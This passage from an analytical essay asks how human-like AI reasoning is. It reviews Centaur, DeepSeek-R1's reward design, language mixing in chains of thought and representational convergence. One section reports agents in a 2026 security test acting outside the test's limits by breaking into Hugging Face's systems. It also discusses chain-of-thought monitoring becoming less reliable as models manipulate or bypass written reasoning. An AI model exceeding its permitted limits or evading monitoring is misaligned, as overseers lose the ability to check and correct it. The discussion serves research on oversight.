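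Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to match Centaur's predictions with five general-purpose models that had no training on Psych-101. When given reward information in the two-step task, these models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, compared with Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). The comparison is very rough because the researchers couldn't see most of the models' probabilities. They instead asked for each choice 150 times and counted the answers, at a setting meant to produce the same answer every time. When they withheld the current trial's reward information from two of the models, the scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, close to guessing. Participants would have learned a trial's outcome only after choosing, so the original scores may depend heavily on information that people didn't have.

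### People and models thinking aloud

Records of reasoning can reveal more about how a person or model reasons than choices can. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models with 1,346 records of people thinking aloud as they worked on 30 problems that the models also attempted. The researchers looked for 28 elements of reasoning drawn from cognitive science, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a result and going back after a failed attempt.

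The models used nearly every element, but not always at the same points as people. Most often they began building a solution before working out what the problem was. Successful attempts by both people and models tended to start with the relevant features and constraints. When people failed, their reasoning became incoherent and they referred more to the limits of their own knowledge, whereas the models' reasoning stayed highly coherent even when they failed.

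The researchers then instructed models to follow the order of steps found in successful attempts. For a dilemma, this meant identifying the conflicting positions, listing possible resolutions, and then working out where each would lead. The strongest models became 9.7 percentage points more accurate on loosely defined problems in general and 18.8 points more accurate on dilemmas, while weaker models became less accurate. At least the strongest models, then, seem to differ from people partly in which procedure they choose, since they could follow a better one when told to.

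This is only weak evidence for a high *d*, the non-human fraction of machine work, because many people also start on a solution before they understand the problem. But the researchers took all 28 elements from theories of human thinking, so they could easily have missed a procedure with no human counterpart. The traces also may not show how the models reached their answers. People think some steps without saying them, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its arithmetic included carrying a 1, which it had not done.

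### How much comes from human text

Llama's score may matter more for *d* than Centaur's. Without any training on Psych-101, Llama scored 0.58 on new participants (lower is better), almost as good as the 0.56 of models that psychologists had built for these tasks. Adding only 0.15% more parameters then put it well ahead. Pretraining on human text seems to have supplied much of what a model needs to predict people. Before Centaur, *Language models and psychological sciences* (2023) had described language models performing like humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

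Some of Llama's success could come from the same patterns that Centaur learns from strings of letters. Llama's developers also haven't disclosed its exact training data, which may have included descriptions of the experiments. A model that can predict people doesn't necessarily act like them when it does other work. For example, a company that asks an AI system to plan delivery routes wants short routes rather than the ones a typical participant would choose.

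Even so, it would be a mistake to presume that machine work is non-human, because a language model starts out able to reproduce a great deal of human behaviour. The argument's conclusion could be false even if only a fairly modest share of machine work followed styles people use. If machines did 80% of all cognitive work and 40% of that work followed such styles, *d* would be 0.6 and the non-human share of all thinking would be 48%, less than half.

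We can't tell from Psych-101 whether the true figure is anywhere near 40%. Most of its choices are quick selections from a few options, while the work companies want from AI systems includes long programs and proofs. Developers train models for that work with reinforcement learning, which may weaken the human habits that pretraining gave them.

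## Reasoning models whose written thoughts drift from ordinary language

Reinforcement learning can reward a language model for correct answers regardless of how it reaches them. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied almost entirely on this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a base model and skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate good replies. The researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored, and they wanted to allow "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways".

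### A reward for the final answer

R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each training question, and each attempt was a chain of thought followed by an answer. A program then marked the answer, by comparing it with the known result in mathematics or by running tests on code. Training compared each attempt with the others at the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

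Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt *i*, and $A_i$ is its advantage. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6.

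Training gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if a successful attempt contains a strange word or a sudden phrase of Chinese, training reinforces it whether or not it helped.

The other part of the reward was for placing the chain of thought and the answer between the right markers, which controlled where the reasoning went but not what it contained. DeepSeek also applied a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. But it replaced the reference with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could still move a long way over the 10,400 steps of training.

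During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Its chains of thought grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became 5 to 7 times as common as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became frequent only after about step 8,000, around when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt. People also recheck their work, so in this respect rewarding only the answers made the model's writing look more like a person thinking aloud.

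### Mixed languages and the reward against them

In other respects R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes combined English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek built R1, the version meant for users, to fix this. It first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. During reinforcement learning it then added a reward for keeping to one language:

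$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

A chain of thought of 400 words with 40 in the wrong language scores 0.9 for language. If a correct answer is worth 1, a correct attempt with that chain of thought earns 1.9, while a wrong attempt written entirely in English earns 1, so being right still counts for much more. But when all 16 attempts at an easy question are correct, their rewards differ only because of language. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards turns small differences in language into large differences in advantage.

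To measure how this reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller model with and without it. The model's language became steadily less consistent without the reward but stayed consistent with it. The reward left performance in mathematics about the same and made performance in coding slightly worse. That is a small loss for readable reasoning, but the loss could be different for R1, which has 671 billion parameters, compared with the smaller model's 7 billion.

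Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for the stage of training that causes models to mix languages. They gave related models the same 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and in English, and counted the answers that switched between the two.

| Model | Latest kind of training | Answers to Chinese problems that mixed languages |
|---|---|---|
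| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning on answers | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning on answers | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and preferences | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on answers | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning on answers | 27.1% |

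Li and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning on answers is the critical stage. The Qwen models fit this conclusion well, but the DeepSeek models fit it less well. R1-Zero mixed languages less often than R1, although only R1 was trained with a reward against mixing them. They suggest this may be because they always took each model's most probable next token. Mixing was also rare on English problems, where it occurred in at most 0.6% of responses from any model trained on answers. Even QwQ-32B-Preview's reasoning on Chinese problems was about 96% Chinese.

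Much of this mixing resembles what bilingual people do. QwQ-32B-Preview used the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, where the Chinese equivalents are more ambiguous and take two tokens instead of one. It also used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division", and sometimes switched languages completely when it got stuck, though this often didn't help. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages more on harder tasks, and most when the question is in neither English nor Chinese. Many people think in two languages, so mixing them doesn't add to *d*, the non-human fraction of machine work.

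Some evidence suggests that mixing languages helps. When Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words in answers to Chinese problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction improved its accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. The restriction also blocked English phrases the model habitually wrote, such as "wait a minute", so disrupting that habit may explain some of the loss on the first test.

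Developers face a similar trade-off when users want to read the reasoning in their own language. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) reports that controlling the language of reasoning lowers accuracy. According to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), accuracy falls most for languages with little training data, although reasoning in the user's language helps on questions about local culture. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes a compromise for Korean, in which models reasoned in English but kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean. In most cases, these models did better than models that reasoned only in English or only in Korean.

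### Shorthand and strange words

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". DeepSeek's language reward would give that phrase the maximum score because every word in it is English.

*The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most odd reasoning text imitates human shorthand. Its main example is DeepSeek-V3.2, whose developers penalised long chains of thought. When this model solves long logic puzzles about animals, it starts dropping verbs and spaces and abbreviating the animals' names. The abbreviations use no fewer tokens than the full words, which is evidence against the idea that the model is starting to develop a more efficient private language. For example, "Dog" is one token while "Dg" is two, and one passage took 92 tokens in shorthand but 89 when the author wrote it out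 in full.

Another clue is that a model, in one chain of thought, wrote a Chinese character that made no sense in context but is pronounced the same as the correct one. People often make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically. A language model doesn't type, so it had probably learned the mistake from text that people typed in a hurry.

Some commenters on the post accepted this account of the shorthand but thought o3 was different. A word's meaning can drift even when the new use is no more efficient, because nothing in the reward keeps it fixed. One commenter cited a study which found that, on a set of difficult science questions, o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears on ordinary web pages. The commenter also quoted OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, a 2026 model, according to which 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts,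 compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. These foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them.

The post's author conceded that the strange words are very common in o3 but saw them as a weakness that better training would remove. Another commenter, who had helped study o3's reasoning, replied that the repetitive phrases seemed to come almost entirely from its later safety training. Before that training, o3 repeated itself less, but the meanings of some words had already shifted. One comment compared this earlier reasoning to personal notes typed on a phone, which probably nobody else could read.

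Outsiders can't easily settle this because the companies publish few complete chains of thought from their closed models. Smaller experiments can be hard to check too. A commenter on *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain of Thought* trained a model on prediction markets and penalised reasoning much longer or shorter than 1,000 tokens. The model's reasoning drifted into gibberish, but the commenter had deleted the logs, so nobody can check why.

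Strange words are only indirect evidence about *d*, because *d* depends on the procedure. A person's unreadable private notes may describe an ordinary calculation. A chain of thought can also be coherent from one sentence to the next and still skip steps that only a strong model could fill in, as *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

### Reasoning without words

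A language model does much of its work in vectors, which are lists of thousands of numbers, and choosing a token discards most of that information. If the vector makes "left" slightly more likely than "right", the model may write "left" and continue from there. Some researchers have therefore trained models to use the vector itself as the next input. Coconut, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, replaces some written steps with vectors in this way. It did better than written reasoning on a logic task that required planning, but worse on school mathematics.

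A chain of vectors can represent several possibilities at once, which is hard to do in a sentence. The procedure could still resemble a person's, since people also weigh options without putting them into words. But because there would be no text to read, researchers would have to trace the network to find out, as they did to learn how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers.

Models that reason in words are also getting better at working without them. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki gives this as one of three reasons why a model's chain of thought now reveals less than it did. OpenAI relies on reading the chain of thought to check whether its models are doing what they should. It tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide anything there. But Pachocki says that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing".

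His first reason is that models now reason while they talk to people, work with other AI systems and use software. Developers have to supervise much of that communication, and it is increasingly hard to keep that supervision from affecting the reasoning. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining has made them much more capable even when they write no reasoning.

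None of these reasons requires the model's language to drift. If a model worked out the answer before it began to write, its chain of thought could be in perfect English and still reveal less, without its style of reasoning becoming less human. Pachocki also thinks the problems may be solvable, for example by combining chains of thought with direct readings of the network's internal activity.

He calls these minds alien because of how they may generalise, or extend what they learned in training to new situations. Machine intelligence comes from a very different process than human intelligence, so he argues that we can't assume it will extend human principles as a person would. His example is a security test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against tricking people into helping them, but did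 other things that were outside the limits of the test and against the spirit of what they had learned.

Someone who understood why tricking the staff was wrong would probably have seen that the break-in was wrong too. But people also obey the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose, so the example doesn't show that the agents reasoned in a way no person would. The general argument doesn't show this either. Machines' different origin is a reason not to assume that they generalise as people do, but they might do so anyway. Pachocki has a stake in how people see these systems, and Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte* finds a contradiction in OpenAI warning about a race it is helping to lead. But his admission that OpenAI is losing a way to check its own models doesn't make the company look good.

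### New reasoning or better selection

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use its best existing methods more often, then those methods came from pretraining, which is mostly on human text. If it creates new methods, they could be unlike anything people do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving the problem is

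$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of success on each attempt at any of ten problems. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54% of the problems on average and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solves 60% and the base model over 99%.

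Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. For programming and images, the base models had already been through some post-training. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, longer training raised single-attempt accuracy from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

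With hundreds of attempts, a model might guess the right number. So the researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest problems each model had solved on a school mathematics test. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Luck also can't easily explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

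They then asked how likely the base model was to write what the trained model wrote. They measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model finds each token of a text more predictable:

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T}\right)^{1/T}$$

where *T* is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to token *t* after reading the problem and the tokens before it. The base model found the trained model's answers about as predictable as the likeliest of its own. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already there in the base model. But this comparison covered just two problems. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so a text can be predictable almost everywhere and still contain one unexpected step that solves the problem.

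R1-Zero learned by comparing the rewards for 16 attempts at each problem, which suggests why reinforcement learning might be limited to selection. If all 16 fail, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from their answers. At least one of the 16 succeeds about 15% of the time if each has a 1 in 100 chance, but only about 0.16% of the time if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Self-play in Go avoids this difficulty because one side wins every game, however badly both play.

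Longer training could overcome this limit in stages. Practice on easier problems might raise the chance of solving a hard one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50, and the model could then learn from the hard one too. In ProRL, a 2025 study, NVIDIA researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They reported that it solved some problems its base model could not solve in any number of attempts. A curriculum, which moves from easier problems to harder ones, sets up these stages deliberately. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

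Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. One of the programming models they tested had trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and the models in their main experiments had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Raising the number of attempts per problem in training from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Their result probably holds for short training runs on small models, but it doesn't establish a general rule about reinforcement learning.

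They also found that a small model could solve more problems, at any number of attempts, after learning from R1's chains of thought. This makes it less clear what we can learn about human reasoning from a base model's abilities. Developers can add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) studies all three together. If mid-training includes reasoning written by earlier models, reinforcement learning starts with a model that has already learned partly from machine-written text.

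Training can raise *d* even if it only selects among procedures the base model already uses. Suppose that 2% of the model's attempts at a type of problem use a procedure no person uses, which always works, while the other 98% use a human procedure that works one time in five. If each round of training copied the correct attempts in proportion to how often they occurred, the unfamiliar procedure's share would rise from 2% to 9%, then to 34%, then to 72%. Most of the model's work on such problems would then be non-human in style. Yue and colleagues could therefore be right about where reasoning comes from even if *d* is high.

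### What pulls reasoning back towards people

Developers will probably keep rewarding results, because that makes models better at work a program can check. They also have a reason to reward brevity, since every token costs money. Neither reward keeps a model's written thoughts in ordinary language, and strange wording could outlast the training that produced it. *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* predicts that a model will probably pick up an earlier model's odd phrases if developers train it on that model's chains of thought.

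But strange language also has drawbacks. Customers want to follow the reasoning they pay for, and engineers need to find out why a model failed. Agents that work with people must write messages, plans and code that their colleagues can use. DeepSeek's experiment suggests that a developer can keep reasoning in one language with a small loss of performance. If drifting words are mostly noise, as the post's author believes, removing them might even improve performance.

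Chains of thought already seem to differ between companies' models. Commenters on *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains of Thought* reported odd reasoning in models from several developers but not in Anthropic's, and one suspected that Anthropic was training its models to be readable. A commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* wrote that Anthropic had accidentally exposed some models' reasoning to the system that graded them. So it isn't clear whether models reason in ordinary English by default or because training put pressure on their reasoning.

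Such pressure acts more directly on words than on procedures. A reward for readable English could change how the model describes an unfamiliar procedure without changing the procedure, so the text would look more human while *d* stayed the same. To keep the procedure itself familiar, a developer would have to reward each step for being one a person might take, and would give up any better method the model might have found.

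The push away from human procedures is strongest in work that a program can check. Suppose half of all machine work were of this kind and reinforcement learning made all of it non-human in style, while people judged the other half and kept it familiar. Then *d* would be 0.5, and even if machines did all thinking, only half of it would be non-human in style. For most thinking to be non-human in style, unfamiliar procedures would also have to spread into work that people judge, where developers can choose whether to reward the result alone or the reasoning as well.

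## The claim that all capable models converge on one picture of the world

Reinforcement learning may pull a model's reasoning away from people's, but every model still has to deal with the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this shared world is making neural networks more alike as they improve. Under this hypothesis, networks with different data and objectives approach "a shared statistical model of reality", even if one learns only from images and another only from text.

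The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. A photograph of a dog and a caption describing it are like two shadows of the same animal. Each network is trained on only one kind of shadow, but a good enough account of either kind would have to describe the dog itself.

The hypothesis is about representations, the patterns of numbers inside networks, so it is most directly relevant to how much AI systems differ from one another. It is relevant to *d*, the non-human fraction of machine work, only if human brains arrive at the same picture and systems with similar representations also reason similarly.

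### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers can compare two networks by checking which items each network places close together. They can't compare the networks' numbers directly, because nothing links the tenth number in one network to the tenth in the other. Suppose a vision model encodes six photographs and a language model encodes their captions. For each item, we list its two nearest neighbours in each model and count how many appear on both lists.

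| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | dog, sledge | dog, cat | 1 |
| Sledge | wolf, car | dog, car | 1 |
| Car | bus, sledge | bus, sledge | 2 |
| Bus | car, sledge | car, sledge | 2 |

The vision model might place the wolf near the sledge because both photographs are full of snow, while the language model places the sledge near the dog because people write about dogs pulling sledges. In general, if $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the *k* nearest neighbours of item *i* in the two models, the score for *n* items is

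$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{k}$$

Here the models share 10 of 12 neighbours, so the score is 0.83. But unrelated models would average *k* / (*n* − 1), which is 0.4 for a collection this small.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and compared ten neighbours for each, so two unrelated models would share less than 1% of neighbours on average by chance. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more of 19 visual tasks were more like one another.

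The highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16. That is about 16 times chance, but the models still shared, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference between the models.

### Corrections for size

Larger models can score higher on similarity even when their representations have not converged. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons. On some measures, unrelated representations look more alike when each contains more numbers. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to score high by coincidence.

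To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that each image had a random one, then repeated the whole comparison many times. If τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, a real score *s* becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

For example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5.

After the correction, the correlation between neighbour overlap and the language models' ability stayed near 0.85. But the correlation for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly have the same items as neighbours, but that there is little evidence of convergence in the overall arrangement.

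You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap compares nearby items and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole collection and depends on distances. They therefore measured overlap in the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. More capable models shared more of these links, but the trend flattened when the links also had to have similar lengths. In their view, models converge across the whole collection, but much more on which items are related than on how far apart they are.

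Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the original measure. They also questioned the correction for size. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, corrected CKA still trended in the same direction in all four model families they tested. They conclude that whether the whole arrangement converges is still an open question.

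A small technical choice can reverse the result. Huh and colleagues had cut off extreme values in the representations before comparing them. Shi and colleagues found that, with this step, larger BLOOMZ models were more similar to vision models at middle layers, but without it they were less similar on both CKA and neighbour overlap.

### Millions of images

A collection of 1,024 images may contain only a few cars, so two models can easily pick the same ones as neighbours. In a collection of millions, a vision model might pick cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks captions about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared one model of each kind and found that the overlap between their neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

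Some fall is expected, because the ten nearest items out of 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024. But pairs of models that both learned from images, or both from text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

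Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether the original trend had continued. The trend predicted that language models would become more similar to vision models as they improved. Recent models did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge without becoming more similar in this way. The trend partly continued when ability was measured by text prediction or common sense. The study used the same vision models throughout, so better vision models might still bring the two closer.

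### Translation without paired examples

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for convergence. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole piece of text. Translating one model's embeddings into another's normally requires examples of the same text embedded by both. Jha and colleagues trained a translator using embeddings of different texts from each model.

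The method is a little like matching two unlabelled maps of the same country by the shape of the coast and the spacing of the towns. It would be unlikely to work if each model arranged texts in its own way. The translations came close to the second model's real embeddings, even when the models differed in architecture, size and training data. Jha and colleagues warn that someone who obtained a database of embeddings could use the method to recover sensitive information about the original documents.

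The models in this result all learned from text, and text models also stayed similar in Koepke and colleagues' larger collections. The result is strong evidence that text models differ only to a limited extent. It is weaker evidence that the world causes their similarity, because they also have human writing in common.

### Three possible causes

Huh and colleagues give a mathematical reason why different kinds of data could lead to one representation. They consider a contrastive learner, a network that learns to tell pairs of things that occur together from random pairs. Under ideal conditions, its representations *f* of two things *a* and *b* satisfy

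$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together and *c* is a constant. If dogs appear in 5% of scenes, leads in 2%, and both in 1%, they occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm is 2.3. If every photograph and every caption recorded the scene completely, the frequencies would be the same in both, so both learners would end up with the same similarities.

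Real captions leave out much of what an image shows. Huh and colleagues found that longer captions brought language models closer to vision models, as the theory predicts. But Koepke and colleagues found that the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words, when language and vision models were still much less similar than two vision models are to each other. So missing detail doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

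Even if the data could support a single representation, training still has to find it. Huh and colleagues suggest that training on more tasks helps, because fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. For example, a network that only has to separate animals from vehicles can arrange the animals in any way, but having to name each species as well rules out some arrangements. CLIP, a vision model that learned from images with their captions, became less similar to language models after further training on sorting images into fixed categories, which fits this explanation. But the further training didn't use captions, so the number of tasks may not be the cause.

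More data and tasks may also leave the arrangement undecided. If one layer of a network produces the representation **h** and the next multiplies it by **W**, then for any invertible matrix **V**

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{V}^{-1})(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h})$$

For instance, one layer could double a number and the next could halve it. The network's output would stay the same, but the distances between its representations would change. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of small linear networks to reproduce their inputs. With ordinary training, none of 48 pairs agreed closely on distances at any finite amount of data, and none of 500 did in the limit of unlimited data.

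The experiment gave more support to another proposed cause, a preference for simple solutions. Huh and colleagues list weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, among the things that push networks towards simplicity. When Shi and colleagues added it, the pairs agreed reliably once each network had about 4,000 training examples. The researchers predicted that more realistic image-recognition networks would not reliably share neighbours closely without weight decay, but all 96 pairs did share them closely without it when given 250,000 images.

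The remaining cause of convergence is size. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it, and so more likely to learn the same representation as other large networks. This works only if their objectives have the same best solution. Shi and colleagues compared two contrastive objectives in a mathematical model small enough to solve. With 17 billion examples, learners with different objectives put the distances among eight test items in the same order in 94 of 96 pairs, but the distances still differed after a trillion examples. If larger models behave the same way, developers who use different objectives could end up with models that agree on which items are closest to each other but never on all the distances between them.

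### Comparisons with human brains

Huh and colleagues extend their argument to brains, which have to make sense of the same images and sounds as models. To compare a model with a brain, researchers give both the same pictures or sentences. They record the brain's response, often with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow, and look for a match with the model's internal numbers.

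*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that better models match brain recordings more closely in both language and vision, and calls this convergent evolution. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) found that vision models that perform better on new images are more similar to one another and to human fMRI responses. According to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), Hosseini and colleagues found in 2024 that agreement between models predicts how well they match the brain. We would expect these results if models and brains were approaching the same picture of the world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests that expectation by checking whether the factors that supposedly bring models together also bring them closer to the brain.

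But a close match to brain data may not reveal much about a particular model. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that networks with very different architectures and training match the data about equally well, especially when researchers use a flexible formula to connect the two. A good match therefore can't show which of them works like a brain. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as one species perceives it. The paper argues that systematic differences between perceptual systems contradict strong claims of universality.

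fMRI is also slow. It averages brain activity over seconds, and many mental steps take a fraction of a second. *Alignment between Brains and AI* accepts that its recordings may miss such fine-grained changes. The comparisons are therefore better evidence about what a brain and a model both encode than about how either gets from a question to an answer.

### What convergence would change

If the hypothesis is true, AI systems will become more alike as they improve. Ten companies could train models on different data and still get much the same picture of the world. A hospital that asked several of these models for a second opinion would gain less than it expected, because if they all represent two diseases as more similar than they are, they may all confuse the two.

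*d* might also fall if human brains are near the point on which the models converge. But brains model only the part of the world that people can sense in a lifetime. Models that learn from protein sequences or millions of medical scans could converge with one another on distinctions that people never make. As these models improved, they would then become more like one another and less like people.

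Much machine work may also fall outside the hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues limit to systems that do many tasks well. A system that only predicts protein shapes may find shortcuts that don't help with other tasks. Huh and colleagues also note that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make AI systems human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. A low *d* would then depend on developers' goals, and *d* could rise if those goals changed.

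### Similar representations and different procedures

Two systems can represent a problem in the same way and then solve it differently. The Clock and Pizza networks, for example, both place numbers on circles but add them by different methods. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for a similar difference among language models from eight families, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness.

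Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a simple probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct. The models' average CKA similarity was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode questions in similar ways but produce answers differently.

CKA tends to overstate similarity in wide networks, but the layers before and after the split are equally wide, so width alone can't easily explain the drop in similarity. Differences in vocabulary might explain some of it, because the last layers are involved in selecting a token and different models divide text into different tokens. Their representations could therefore diverge in those layers even if their reasoning did not.

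The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). If they succeeded because they shared an accurate picture of the world, they should have been more alike on the problems they solved. This was true only in mathematics, where they scored 0.89 for similarity on the easy problems and 0.76 on the hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, but it fits what happened in Go, where a network that had never seen a human game often chose the same moves as professionals. How much models vary in their reasoning may depend on how many methods work for a task, even when the models have the same representations.

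A shared representation may not affect a model's answers. Usama and Chang trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answers were correct, then applied the probe to other models. It was right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that the probe used changed 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers.

### One world or one internet

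Two models might both represent dogs and cats as similar because the animals are similar, or because people write about them together and photograph them in the same living rooms. Koepke and colleagues say that agreement on broad categories is "expected from overlapping internet data". Similar architectures can also make models' representations similar without training. In Usama and Chang's study, the average similarity between untrained models, measured by CKA, was 0.864, higher than the 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing, so a high CKA score is poor evidence that two models have learned the same thing.

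Huh and colleagues' study of colour is better evidence that the world is the cause. They measured how similar colours are in two separate ways, using how often the colours appear close together in small photographs and how language models represent colour words. Both methods arranged the colours roughly as people perceive them. Overlapping text can't explain this, because the photographs contained only pixels. But people chose what to photograph and used cameras designed to suit human eyes.

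Philosophers object more generally that correlation alone doesn't settle what a mental state represents. A state that occurs when someone sees a horse may also occur when they see a cow on a dark night, so it could represent horses or "horses and cows on dark nights". This is known as the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of similarity between models can't solve it. A model's pattern for "dog", for example, correlates with both dogs and what people tend to say about dogs. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share a structure of meanings but rejects the claim that this structure reflects an underlying reality. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers also don't agree on what the models would be converging to.

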